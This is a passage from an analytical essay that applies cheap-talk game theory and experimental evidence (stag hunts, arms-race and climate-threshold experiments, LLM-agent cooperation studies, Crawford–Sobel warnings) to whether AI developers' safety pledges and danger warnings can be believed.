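| Fairly tough, 0.05 | −49.1 | **−48.8** | −61.8 |
| Peaceable, 0.5 | −499.1 | −488.4 | **−72.2** |

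No developer can do better by departing from the message and action assigned to its type. Both developers hold back 87.7% of the time, only one races 7.6% of the time, and both race the remaining 4.7%. Without talk, both would always race. Every type, including the committed racers, gains from talk.

### What a pledge and a refusal reveal

Both the most sincere developers and the most dangerous ones say Dove, so the message doesn't reassure a listener about the worst case. The chance that B is very tough is 4.0% before the conversation and 4.1% after B says Dove. A does learn that B isn't fairly tough.

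This is enough to stop the spread of fear. Suppose A expected every developer with a cost below 0.0636 to race. A would then race if its own cost were below 0.096, which would make B more fearful, and repeating this reasoning would lead everyone to race. After an exchange of Doves, the fairly tough types are ruled out and only the 4.1% who are very tough will race. A's threshold for racing falls to 0.063, just below the lowest cost among the peaceable types, so they can all hold back.

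The pledge carries information only because fairly tough developers refuse to make it. If they started saying Dove too, every developer would send the same message, and rivals would again learn nothing from it.

In this equilibrium, a refusal proves that the speaker would hold back in the right circumstances, because a committed racer wants its rival to hold back and so would never refuse. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a hawkish talker is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" but later concluded successful arms control talks, once he was convinced that the Soviets wouldn't take advantage of his country. The example supports the general idea that a hawk can be a serious negotiating partner, but reaching agreement took years and many meetings, while the model allows each side one word.

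It is also hard to see how real rivals would learn to treat two refusals as a cue to hold back. In the worked example, both developers refuse in only about one pairing in 2,000, yet a fairly tough developer benefits from refusing only when its rival also refuses.

Baliga and Sjöström point out that in any equilibrium where talk prevents some races, committed racers must sometimes betray a peaceful rival by racing alone. Preventing this would require them to reveal themselves, which they have no reason to do. But most insincere pledges come from less extreme types. Only about one in 40 of the very tough developers is a committed racer, and the others would have held back if they had been certain their rival would too.

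### How rare committed racers must be

With costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, μ is both the gain from racing alone and the share of committed racers. The results get worse quickly as it grows:

| μ | x | y | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 95.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.064 | 87.7% | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.102 | 0.182 | 67.5% | 16.7% | 15.8% |
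| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 45.3% | 15.6% | 39.1% |

When μ is small, x is roughly the square root of 2μ. Making committed racers 100 times rarer therefore makes insincere pledges only about 10 times rarer.

Above a certain μ, the two equations have no solution, so this kind of equilibrium disappears and these messages can't prevent the race. *Computing Equilibria of Semi-algebraic Economies Using Triangular Decomposition and Real Solution Classification* (2013) solves the game exactly for evenly spread costs. When d is 1.5, its formula requires 2 − 35.75μ − μ² to be positive, which means μ must be below about 0.056. Just below that point, both developers still hold back about 44% of the time.

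Below the limit, the equations have a second solution. When μ is 0.001, its cutoffs are about 0.001 and 0.4995, so half of all developers say Hawk. A developer that says Dove is then very unlikely to be lying, but both developers hold back only half the time, because one that says Dove often faces one that says Hawk. The babbling equilibrium also remains. A listener therefore can't interpret a pledge from its content alone and has to know how willing other developers would have been to refuse to make it.

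### Why one-way talk fails in a similar game

The proof of Baliga and Morris's theorem relies on the speaker being able to switch to a more persuasive message and still act as planned. A fairly tough developer can't do that here. It plans to hold back if it hears Hawk and race if it hears Dove, which works because its rival will do the same in each case. If it says Dove instead, the chance that its rival holds back rises from 2% to 94%, but its plan no longer matches its rival's behavior, because a rival that said Hawk will now race and one that said Dove will probably hold back. The developer can change its plan, but it can't tell whether a rival that said Dove is very tough or peaceable.

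But private information on both sides doesn't guarantee useful talk. In *Pre-play Communication in Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Fey, Kim and Rothenberg, 2007), two players choose how much to do, not just whether to act. Talk can usually reveal all their private information if their actions are unlimited, but limits can make it less informative or useless. AI developers face such limits, including how many chips they can buy.

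Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, study a game much like Baliga and Sjöström's and find that costless talk never conveys information. Two groups meet repeatedly, each time through an older member of one group and a younger member of the other, and only the older member speaks. Each group is either normal, with stag hunt payoffs, or bad, and always chooses conflict. Every speaker wants the listener to cooperate, so the argument behind Baliga and Morris's theorem applies.

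Two assumptions explain the different result. Only one side speaks, so a speaker can't use its message to find out what the listener will do. There is also no fairly tough type. Normal speakers differ in how much past experience has alarmed them, but all have the same payoffs, so none is in the middle position that leads some of Baliga and Sjöström's players to say Hawk. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's paper is inconsistent about whether a reply from the listener would help. A remark in the text suggests that it could, but a proposition in the appendix states that it could not, so their one-way result is safer to rely on.

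They then attach a tiny cost to saying Dove, which is lowest for normal speakers with a reassuring history. In their construction, only those speakers say it, and the listener sometimes cooperates in response. When the cost is small, the probability of cooperation is proportional to it, so it is also small. The construction also has a flaw at very small costs, where even the speaker who says Dove goes on to choose conflict, and a listener who knows this has no reason to cooperate.

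### Reading AI pledges with this model

For AI, the model suggests asking which developers would have refused to pledge. In the worked example, the messages carry information even though two developers would both say Dove about 95% of the time. So when rival chief executives endorse a slowdown within hours of one another, their agreement alone can't show whether the statements carry information. It would help to know whether a company that was willing to race, but open to restraint, could have declined and would have seen some advantage in declining.

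In the earlier example with a prize of 100, that advantage is hard to find. If a fairly tough developer and its rival both say Hawk, both hold back instead of racing, which is worth 50 − 5 = 45 to the developer when D is 100. But by saying Hawk, the developer gives up the chance to race alone against a peaceable rival, which is worth 44 − 5 = 39. Saying Hawk is therefore worthwhile only if refusers are at least 87% as common as peaceable developers. Across the whole stag hunt range, there must be at least two refusers for every three sincere pledgers. In Baliga and Sjöström's game with a μ of 0.001, about one for every 40 is enough, because a racer gains so little from its rival's restraint. If racing AI developers benefit greatly when a competitor slows down, a few refusals won't make the other pledges informative.

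Refusing to pledge must also carry little or no penalty. In the worked example, no fairly tough developer gains more than about 0.0005 by saying Hawk instead of Dove, which is less than 1% of its cost of racing. The equilibrium could adjust to a small penalty, such as bad press, but only with many more developers refusing. If the penalty exceeded about 0.044, the equilibrium would break down. Public pressure on every AI company to pledge caution could therefore make each pledge less informative.

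The assumption of independent types is doubtful too. A leader's conscience or a company's need for revenue may well be independent of its rival's, but developers also base their fears on shared evidence about how dangerous AI is. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) examine two countries that are both unsure about the state of military technology, which determines whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Each gets a slightly inaccurate private reading of it. Both countries can be certain that they face a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain, and still never cooperate, because doubt remains at some higher level of what each knows about the other's knowledge.

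In the versions that Acharya and Ramsay study, talk can't change the outcome when there is one speaker with any finite set of messages. It also can't when there are two speakers with two messages each, if a country must be more than 7/8 sure of the other before cooperating. They acknowledge that they have no general proof. According to them, Baliga and Sjöström's result differs because independent costs give types different reasons for choosing a message, while uncertainty about a common fact doesn't. Baliga and Sjöström's mechanism therefore seems better suited to doubts about a rival's values than to doubts about the technology.

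Whether a pledge can inform also depends on the payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström need committed racers to be rare, so their result is relevant only if AI resembles the stag hunt that Katzke and Futerman describe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which no message would help. But its security payoff is a country's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, with no term for a catastrophe that hurts both, so its conclusion is largely built into its assumptions. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) adds that talk can restore trust when each side becomes more aggressive because it expects aggression. In a game of chicken, where each side backs down if it expects the other to press on, conflict comes from failed deterrence, and reassuring a rival might only encourage it to press on.

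A lopsided race could also remove the two-way uncertainty that lets the messages carry information. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that may use powerful AI to gain a decisive advantage. Only that state has private information, about whether it would then violate its rival's sovereignty, so its promises of restraint are closer to the one-way case.

Pledges would be less reassuring with more developers. If the same types still said Dove, a developer that heard it from three rivals would face a 12% chance that at least one was very tough, up from 4% with one rival. If a single racer can hurt everyone who holds back, many of the peaceable developers with lower costs would no longer take the risk.

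The model also gives each developer only one decision, while a real race lasts for years. This approximation is better when rivals take a long time to notice cheating, because they can't respond until then. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) surveys repeated security dilemmas in which players can gradually learn about their opponent's type. A developer in that position can judge its rival's next pledge in light of what the rival did after the last one.

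## Do pledges change what players do in experiments?

Aumann expected promises of restraint to change nothing in a stag hunt where even a racer wants its rival to hold back, but Farrell and Rabin suspected that they would help considerably. Two sets of researchers tested this in the 1990s with people playing for money and got very different results. The players saw neutral labels for their choices, such as A and B or 1 and 2. Here, "holding back" means the choice that pays most if both players make it, and "racing" means the choice that protects a player who doubts its partner.

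### Promises in a stag hunt

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In each round, one player marked A or B on a form that read "I intend to play". The partner read it, and then both chose. One version of the game multiplied the payoffs of the earlier stag hunt by ten: 90 each for mutual restraint, 70 each for mutual racing, 80 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. Two other versions raised the payoff for holding back alone to 10 or 50. For holding back to make sense, a player needed to be between 67% and 87.5% sure that its partner would also hold back, depending on the version.

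Senders promised to hold back 95% of the time, and 94% of those who promised kept their word. With messages, both players held back in 86% of pairings, compared with 13% to 21% without them. The rate without messages also fell as the rounds went on. Once players could send messages, the amount of trust a version of the game required made almost no difference.

Charness used a prisoner's dilemma to test whether the students simply felt bound by what they had written. Racing against a partner who held back paid 120, while holding back too paid 90. Senders promised to hold back 79% of the time, but only 7 of the 71 who promised did so, and both players held back in 2 of 90 pairings. So a written promise had little force of its own. Promises worked in the stag hunt, where a sender whose promise was believed did best by keeping it.

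Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, got a much less encouraging result at the University of Manchester. Their players sat at computers and met a new opponent in each of ten rounds. Both players announced an intention at the same moment and then chose. The researchers used three stag hunts, which differ in what a racer gains or loses by deceiving its opponent:

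| Effect of deceit on a racer | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Race alone | Both race | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 80% |
| Gains 200 | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 700 | 87.5% |
| Loses 200 | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 900 | 75% |

Talk raised joint restraint from 2% of pairings to 70% in a game where deceit had no effect on a racer's payoff, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in a game where deceit increased it. Players promised to hold back about equally often in the two games (86% and 81% of the time). When both players promised, both kept their word in 93% of cases in the first game (137 of 148) but only 25% in the second (32 of 130).

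Talk may even have done some harm in the game where players could gain by deceiving each other. It raised from 27% to 47% the share of pairings in which one player held back and the other raced. The shares that Clark and colleagues report imply an average payoff of 649 points without talk and 638 with it. In the game where deceit gained nothing, talk raised the average from 684 to 886. A pledge that only some rivals believe can therefore be worse than no pledge, because those who believe it may hold back while their rivals race.

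This comparison isn't a perfect test of Aumann's objection, because the game that rewarded deceit also required more trust. But the amount of trust required made little difference in Barcelona, so the extra trust seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

In the game where deceit hurts a racer, a promise to hold back passes both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, so players could safely believe it. Yet players made that promise only about half the time, and they mostly settled on mutual racing. Mutual racing paid 900 and mutual restraint paid 1,000, and Clark and colleagues suspect that the difference was too small for players to risk ending up with nothing by holding back alone. Believable talk can thus help two developers coordinate on racing if neither thinks that racing together is very bad.

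### Why did the two experiments disagree?

The payoffs can't explain why Charness's results differed from Manchester's. He used his own procedure to rerun the Manchester game in which deceit was profitable. Every sender promised to hold back, and both players held back in 84% of pairings, compared with 18.5% in Manchester.

| Game | Messages | Both hold back without messages | Both hold back with messages |
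|---|---|---|---|
| Charness, three stag hunts | One-way, on paper | 13–21% | 84–88% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | One-way, on paper | Not tested | 2% |
| Clark and colleagues, deceit gains nothing | Two-way, by computer | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, deceit pays | Two-way, by computer | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, same payoffs as the row above | One-way, on paper | Not tested | 84% |

Charness offers several possible reasons but draws no firm conclusion. Two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one, a handwritten promise may be more convincing than a computer message, and students in the two cities may have had different beliefs about what others would believe.

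In an earlier experiment by the economist Russell Cooper and colleagues, which used the payoffs under which players gain nothing from deceit, joint restraint reached 53% with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that two-way messages are harder to interpret. Two-way messages therefore aren't worse in general, although they might be when players have a reason to distrust each other.

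Differences in belief seem the most natural explanation, because a stag hunt rewards players for doing what others expect. In Barcelona, promises were reliable enough that players did better by trusting them. In Manchester, when both players had promised to hold back in the game that rewarded deceit, each kept the promise only about half the time, so racing was the better reply. Both groups responded sensibly to the people around them. If this is right, the same pledge could work among one set of AI companies and fail among another with identical payoffs, and we can't tell from the experiments which set the real companies resemble.

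Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion that the order of decisions matters by having senders secretly choose their action before writing a message about it. Of the senders who claimed to have held back, 43% had in fact raced, and both players held back in only 38% of pairings. In theory the order shouldn't matter, because the receiver can't see the action either way. Two of the six groups held back almost all the time, two soon raced almost all the time, and two never settled on either. By the most cautious statistical test, the results didn't differ from play without messages, though other tests found a small benefit.

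Whether a pledge comes before or after the decision matters for reading AI pledges too. A company that says how it will run next year's training resembles Charness's ordinary senders, who could still be influenced by the thought that their partner trusted them. A company that describes a project it has already approved is more like the senders who chose first. This evidence suggests that a rival should trust the second kind of statement less, even if the wording is equally reassuring.

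### When only one player knows which game it is

Players in both experiments knew each other's payoffs, whereas an AI developer doesn't know whether its rival is a committed racer. *Coordination in games with incomplete information* (McDaniel, 2011) reports an experiment with this kind of uncertainty. One player knew whether the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The other knew only the odds, which were 70% for one game and 30% for the other. In the treatments with talk, the informed player first sent a one-word message about what it would do.

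In every game, players earned 4 each if both held back and 2 each if both raced, and a player who held back alone earned 0. A player who raced alone earned 6 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 in a high-risk version of the stag hunt and 1 in a low-risk version. To justify holding back, a player sure of being in the stag hunt needed to be 67% confident that its partner would also hold back in the high-risk version, but only 40% confident in the low-risk one.

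The theorem of Baliga and Morris gives little reason to expect talk to help in either version if the players meet once. An informed player in the prisoner's dilemma gets 6 instead of 2 if its partner believes a false promise, so it should always promise restraint. The results were quite different:

| Version | Game the uninformed player thinks likelier | Both hold back without messages | Both hold back with messages |
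|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Prisoner's dilemma | 25% | 16% |
| High-risk | Stag hunt | 42% | 32% |
| Low-risk | Prisoner's dilemma | 6% | 68% |
| Low-risk | Stag hunt | 35% | 85% |

Talk brought no gain in the high-risk version and a very large gain in the low-risk version. Yet messages in the high-risk version revealed more about which game the players were in. There, informed players promised restraint 75% of the time in the stag hunt and 44% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, so a promise was evidence of a stag hunt. In the low-risk version, the figures were 91% and 87%, so a promise revealed almost nothing about the payoffs. Listeners still did well to trust it, because informed players held back 67% of the time even in the prisoner's dilemma.

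The most likely reason is that each pair stayed together for 16 rounds and swapped roles every four, so a player who cheated in one round had to face the same partner in the next. McDaniel acknowledges that this probably inflates the benefit of talk. The design also can't separate the effects of two differences between the versions, because the low-risk stag hunt both required less trust and gave a racer no reason to deceive. Since the theorem concerns a single encounter, the experiment doesn't overturn it. The experiment does show that a promise can coordinate behavior while revealing almost nothing about the speaker's type.

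### Three minutes of chat before an arms race

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model at the University of Birmingham. Both players had private types, and each pair met only once. Khan told players in the instructions that 10% would be committed racers, 40% fairly tough and 50% peaceable. Each of the four treatments had 40 players, who chose whether to "build" but saw the choices labeled only X and Y.

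| Payoffs | Share who built without talk | Share who built after talk |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceable players can afford to hold back | 55% | 7.5% |
| Fear should spread to everyone | 65% | 7.5% |

In the treatment where theory predicts that fear will spread to everyone, a third of the players still held back when they couldn't talk. The difference between 55% and 65% is four people and isn't statistically significant. Khan suggests that players didn't follow the long chain of reasoning about what others fear. The test was also weak, because a peaceable player who expected all the tougher players to build and all the other peaceable ones to hold back would have earned nearly the same whether they built or held back.

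Talking almost ended the arms race, and only three players built afterward. If the sessions matched the announced shares, four of the 40 players in each treatment were committed racers, who earned more by building whatever their partner did. In that case, at least one committed racer chose not to build after talking.

This is good evidence that conversation can calm an arms race, but not that Baliga and Sjöström's mechanism works. That mechanism depends on fairly tough players refusing to send a fixed, reassuring message. Khan's players instead had three minutes of free chat, in which they could make promises, explain the payoffs, ask questions and respond to the answers. Private talks between company leaders have some of these features, but a press release has none.

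### Pledges when nobody knows the danger point

Unlike these games, climate researchers' threshold experiments include a catastrophe that hits everyone. Players pay from their own funds toward a common target, and all suffer a heavy loss if the group falls short. In several of these experiments, players first propose a group target and pledge an individual contribution, neither of which is binding.

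Cooperation depends heavily on what players know about the danger. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) summarize earlier work in which uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay made it collapse.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Each of ten players can give up units of profit worth 1 apiece, and a catastrophe costs every player 20. Suppose everyone knows that preventing it takes 100 units and that the group has pledged exactly 100. A player who expects the others to keep their pledges wants to keep its own, because withholding one unit would save it 1 and lose it 20. This is a stag hunt, and it remains one if the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 30, because withholding a unit still costs 20 on average.

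Now suppose that the loss is 20 again but the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 units. Withholding one unit makes catastrophe only one percentage point more likely. That raises the player's expected loss by 0.2, less than the 1 it keeps, so it breaks its pledge. But the ten players' combined expected loss rises by 2, so the group would be better off if everyone kept their pledges. Uncertainty about the threshold has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

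Players in the experiments behaved much as this reasoning suggests. When they knew the threshold, their proposals, pledges and contributions matched closely, and most groups avoided catastrophe. When they didn't know it, they pledged less than their own proposals required and contributed less than they had pledged, and most groups gave so little that catastrophe was certain.

In the example, theory also predicts that a player will keep its pledge if the threshold lies within a range narrower than 20 units and break it if the range is wider. When Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range in the laboratory, wide ranges almost always led to catastrophe.

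AI looks more like the uncertain case. Developers disagree about whether there is a danger point, and nobody can say at what level of capability it begins. A company can always tell itself that one more training run probably won't cross it. On this evidence, developers are likely to pledge less than they say is necessary, and to do less than they pledge.

But the dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If each player in the example lost 2,000 in the catastrophe instead of 20, a player would keep its pledge even if the range were almost 2,000 units wide. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty about the threshold, while someone who expects a serious but survivable accident might not. No laboratory can impose a loss as large as extinction, so the climate experiments may underestimate how likely developers who fear it are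 to keep their pledges.

Two other findings are more encouraging. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt about the game and how they expected it to go. The messages helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind, but had no effect on committed free riders. Pledges between AI developers might likewise keep cautious companies from giving up, without changing what reckless ones do.

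### What small stakes can show

The sums in these experiments were small. In the Barcelona prisoner's dilemma, a student who broke a promise to a partner who cooperated earned an extra 30 pesetas, about 20 cents. In Birmingham, a committed racer who betrayed a peaceful partner gained £1 and cost that partner £5.50.

Small stakes make the evidence that people break pledges more convincing and the evidence that they keep them less so. If nine in ten students will break a written promise for 20 to 40 cents, it would be rash to expect a company to keep one that costs it billions. But a student's choice to give up £1 to stay on good terms with a chat partner is weak evidence of how an executive who answers to investors would act.

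Differences between treatments probably carry over to AI companies better than the percentages do. Students in the same city, playing for similar sums, behaved very differently depending on whether they could talk, whether deceit was profitable and whether the sender had already acted. These differences refute the strong claim that listeners must ignore any promise a liar would also make, but they don't show how often AI companies would keep their word.

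Another difference is that most of these students played ten or more rounds and could learn from each one how far to trust a promise. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* found that talk helped even when players had to work out the payoffs through repeated play. Developers facing a real catastrophe may not get a second round. Companies also have lawyers, boards and records of past dealings, and they know who they are dealing with, so they could be more or less trustworthy than anonymous students.

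### Language models and simulated AI races

Researchers have recently repeated some of these games with large language models as the players. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models play a stag hunt. Cooperation rose from 0% to 48.3% when each model could broadcast a single word before choosing. A follow-up paper, *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), gives the second figure as 96.7%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

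In the follow-up, each model earned 10 if all four hunted stag. A model that hunted hare earned 3 whatever the others did, and one that hunted stag earned nothing if any other model didn't. All four cooperated in 77% of rounds. El Mir and colleagues then replaced one model with a program that always said "stag" but hunted hare. Cooperation among the other three fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second. Models from the Mixtral and DeepSeek families usually stopped cooperating permanently after a betrayal, while Qwen and Llama models usually kept trying to cooperate and earned far less.

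A real racer would have had no reason to deceive anyone in this game, because hunting hare earned 3 whatever the others did. The payoffs therefore resemble those of the Manchester game in which deceit gained nothing, and talk worked well among people there too. The experiment shows how much damage one broken promise can do, but it doesn't test whether models would trust a rival that gains from their restraint.

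El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each model could see. When the prompt mentioned the limits, full cooperation fell to between 0% and 5%. When it did not, full cooperation stayed between 80% and 100%. The researchers conclude that models become wary when told that information is missing. They may be right, but the prompts that mentioned the limits also included a question about whether it was safe to cooperate, which alone could have caused some of the wariness.

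Language models do not always play these games as people do. *Communication Enhances LLMs’ Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) finds that messages make models' choices steadier, in ways that match neither cheap-talk theory nor the human experiments. *CoopEval* finds that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas they play only once. These results matter directly if companies let AI agents negotiate for them, but they are weaker evidence about what the companies' leaders would do.

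Two 2026 experiments simulate an AI race, but neither lets players send messages. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not detectably change how often people chose unsafe development.

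The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. In one of the full statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high after the rival had made one. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks than players who were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran after the data failed to support their original hypotheses. The patterns suggest that rivals would weigh a pledge against what they can see the speaker doing.

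The setback in this race hit only the player who had taken the risk, so a rival's restraint made nobody else safer. The experiment therefore tests the effect of competitive pressure rather than fear of a shared setback, and it can't show whether a pledge would have led players to take fewer risks.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with language models and extended it to as many as five players. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe development responded differently to risk, to their rivals' moves and to falling behind. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, and rewording the game could change their choices. Researchers may therefore learn more about the models and the prompts than about AI companies from such simulated races.

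## When can rivals believe each other's warnings about the danger?

In most of these experiments, players talked about what they would do. An AI developer can also make claims about the technology, such as "our tests show that the next model is dangerous." A rival may act on such a warning without trusting the developer's promises. But it will discount the warning, because a developer that wants its competitor to slow down gains by exaggerating.

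Danger comes in degrees, so a vague warning can still be informative, just as Sally's vague claims about her ability can be. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much information such vague messages can convey.

### Why exact warnings fail and rough ones survive

Let t be the danger of the next model on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the speaker knows t. The listener chooses a level of caution, a, and would choose a = t if it knew the danger. Its loss is (a − t)², so it suffers from too much caution as well as too little. The speaker wants the listener's caution to be t + b, where b is the speaker's bias, so the speaker's loss is (a − t − b)².

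Suppose b is 0.1 and the listener believes any number it hears. A speaker that measures a danger of 0.4 wants caution of 0.5, so it reports 0.5. The listener could subtract 0.1 from every report, but the speaker would then report 0.6. The speaker can always add back whatever the listener subtracts, so no discount solves the problem.

A rougher scale works better. Suppose the speaker can say only "low" or "high," with the dividing line at 0.3. The listener responds with the middle of each range, so "low" leads to caution of 0.15 and "high" to 0.65. A speaker that has measured 0.2 wants caution of 0.3, so it says "low" because 0.15 is closer to what it wants than 0.65. At exactly 0.3, the speaker wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses. The line has to be at 0.3 because anywhere else, some speakers near it would prefer to send the wrong message.

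By the same reasoning, each grade of danger must be 4b wider than the one below it. A scale with N grades therefore fits between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| Bias b | Credible grades of danger | Caution in response | Listener's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0.5 | 0.083 |

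When b reaches 0.25, the lowest grade shrinks to nothing. A speaker that has found no danger at all wants caution of at least 0.25. Admitting that it found none would lead to caution of 0, while warning of danger would lead to 0.5, which is at least as close to what it wants. Every speaker therefore gives the warning, so the listener ignores it.

The top grade is always the widest, so talk is least precise about the worst dangers. When b is 0.05, a speaker's message can distinguish a danger of 0.1 from one of 0.2, but not 0.5 from 1. The listener responds to both 0.5 and 1 with caution of 0.73, which is too little if the danger is 1. An admission that the danger is low is more precise, because the speaker would have preferred to say something else.

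The speaker is also worse off because of its bias. When b is 0.1, its average loss is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could commit to reporting the exact truth.

An unreliable channel can help rivals share more information. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) models a channel that occasionally replaces the speaker's message with a random one. A listener that hears "low" allows for this error and acts a little more cautiously than the message alone would justify. The speaker wants that extra caution, so it becomes more willing to admit that the danger is low. When b is 0.1, an error rate of 1 in 126 makes a third grade credible, although it reduces the listener's average loss by less than 3%. With enough noise, some communication is possible even when b is between 0.25 and 0.5.

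A speaker with a large bias may also be able to make a credible comparison. In the MIT lecture *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) gives the example of a seller who has two goods and wants to sell one of them, but doesn't care which. The buyer can therefore believe the seller's statement about which is better, and the statement raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a developer that wants its rival to slow down, and doesn't care why, might credibly say that its model is more dangerous in cyberattacks than in biology. The rival would learn which danger is greater, but not how great either one is. Wolitzky doubts that this kind of talk is robust, because even a slight preference for one answer could determine what the speaker says.

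### What makes the bias larger or smaller?

Crawford and Sobel take b as given, but in an AI race b depends on what the speaker gains and loses from its rival's caution. In a simple extension, the speaker's payoff is ga − λ(a − t)², where g is what the speaker gains in the race from each unit of its rival's caution, and λ is how much the rival's mistakes about the danger hurt the speaker. This payoff is highest when a = t + g/(2λ), so b = g/(2λ).

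The bias b shrinks when the common danger is more serious and grows when the winner-take-all prize is bigger. If λ is 1 and g is 0.2, b is 0.1 and two grades of warning are credible. If the danger becomes more serious for both developers and λ doubles, b falls to 0.05 and a third grade becomes credible. If λ stays at 1 but a bigger prize raises g to 0.5, b is 0.25 and warnings convey nothing.

But the formula assumes that the speaker also loses when its rival is too cautious, whereas a catastrophe harms it only when the rival is not cautious enough. If a needless slowdown by its rival doesn't hurt the speaker, it has nothing to lose by exaggerating and wants the rival to be as cautious as possible, whatever the danger is. Baliga and Morris's argument then applies, and no warning about the level of danger is informative, even if both sides fear the same catastrophe.

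In a joint slowdown, a speaker that exaggerates the danger could lose time and revenue too, because it has to slow down as much as its rival. "We should all slow down" is therefore a more credible warning than "you should slow down," provided that the rival expects the speaker to do the same. The rival still has to decide whether to believe the speaker's promise to slow down.

The two things that make b large also drive the race modeled in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026). Each lab gains from arriving earlier, and each bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. In an illustrative version of the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get through takeoff, a period of very fast AI progress. Neither factor alone explains racing that fast. A common rule on how much the labs put into research would stretch takeoff to 69 months.

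Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and the labs slow to the coordinated pace. Under such a rule, g would be close to zero and labs would have little reason to exaggerate a danger. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments from September 2026, instead audits safety without limiting speed. In Gan's model, it doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Such audits might make warnings easier to check, but labs would still have a motive to exaggerate.

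Sharing the prize would weaken that motive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends sharing because it reduces the incentive to deploy first, but sharing should also make warnings more credible. Suppose the loser receives 30% of the prize instead of nothing. The winner then keeps 70%, so the difference between winning and losing falls from 100% of the prize to 40%. If g falls in proportion, from 0.5 to 0.2, b falls from 0.25 to 0.1, and a rival can again learn something from a warning.

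A warning's credibility may depend on whether the leader or the follower gives it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, only the more advanced firm adds danger. A leader that persuades a distant follower to slow down therefore gains profit but no immediate safety, so the follower should be suspicious. A follower that persuades the leader to slow down gains both profit and immediate safety. It has a stronger reason to want the leader to slow down, but at least part of that reason depends on the danger being real.

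### Why a believed warning may not be enough

A rival may believe a warning and still not act on it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, models two competing labs that each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other. The labs fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap: because they fear losing their position in the race, they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling warnings don't lead to coordinated action.

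Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen with two labs. Each lab would lose 10 in a catastrophe and loses 1 if it runs a safety project. The probability of catastrophe is t if neither lab runs a project, t/2 if one does, and zero if both do. A lab that runs a project alone loses another 2 by falling behind, and its rival gains 1 by pulling ahead.

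Both labs are better off with two projects than with none if the danger, t, is above 10%. But a lab whose rival has no project will start one only if t is above 60%, while a lab whose rival has one will run its own if t is above 40%. At 50%, two labs that already had projects would keep them and lose 1 each, while two labs without projects would not start any and would each face an expected loss of 5. A warning that convinced two labs without projects that the danger had risen from 20% to 50% would therefore not change what either lab did.

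A warning can make the labs in this example willing to keep a joint project going, but each still has to expect the other to start. Promises solved this sort of problem in Charness's stag hunts, so a warning may work best alongside a proposal for what both labs will do next.

### How selective evidence loses its force

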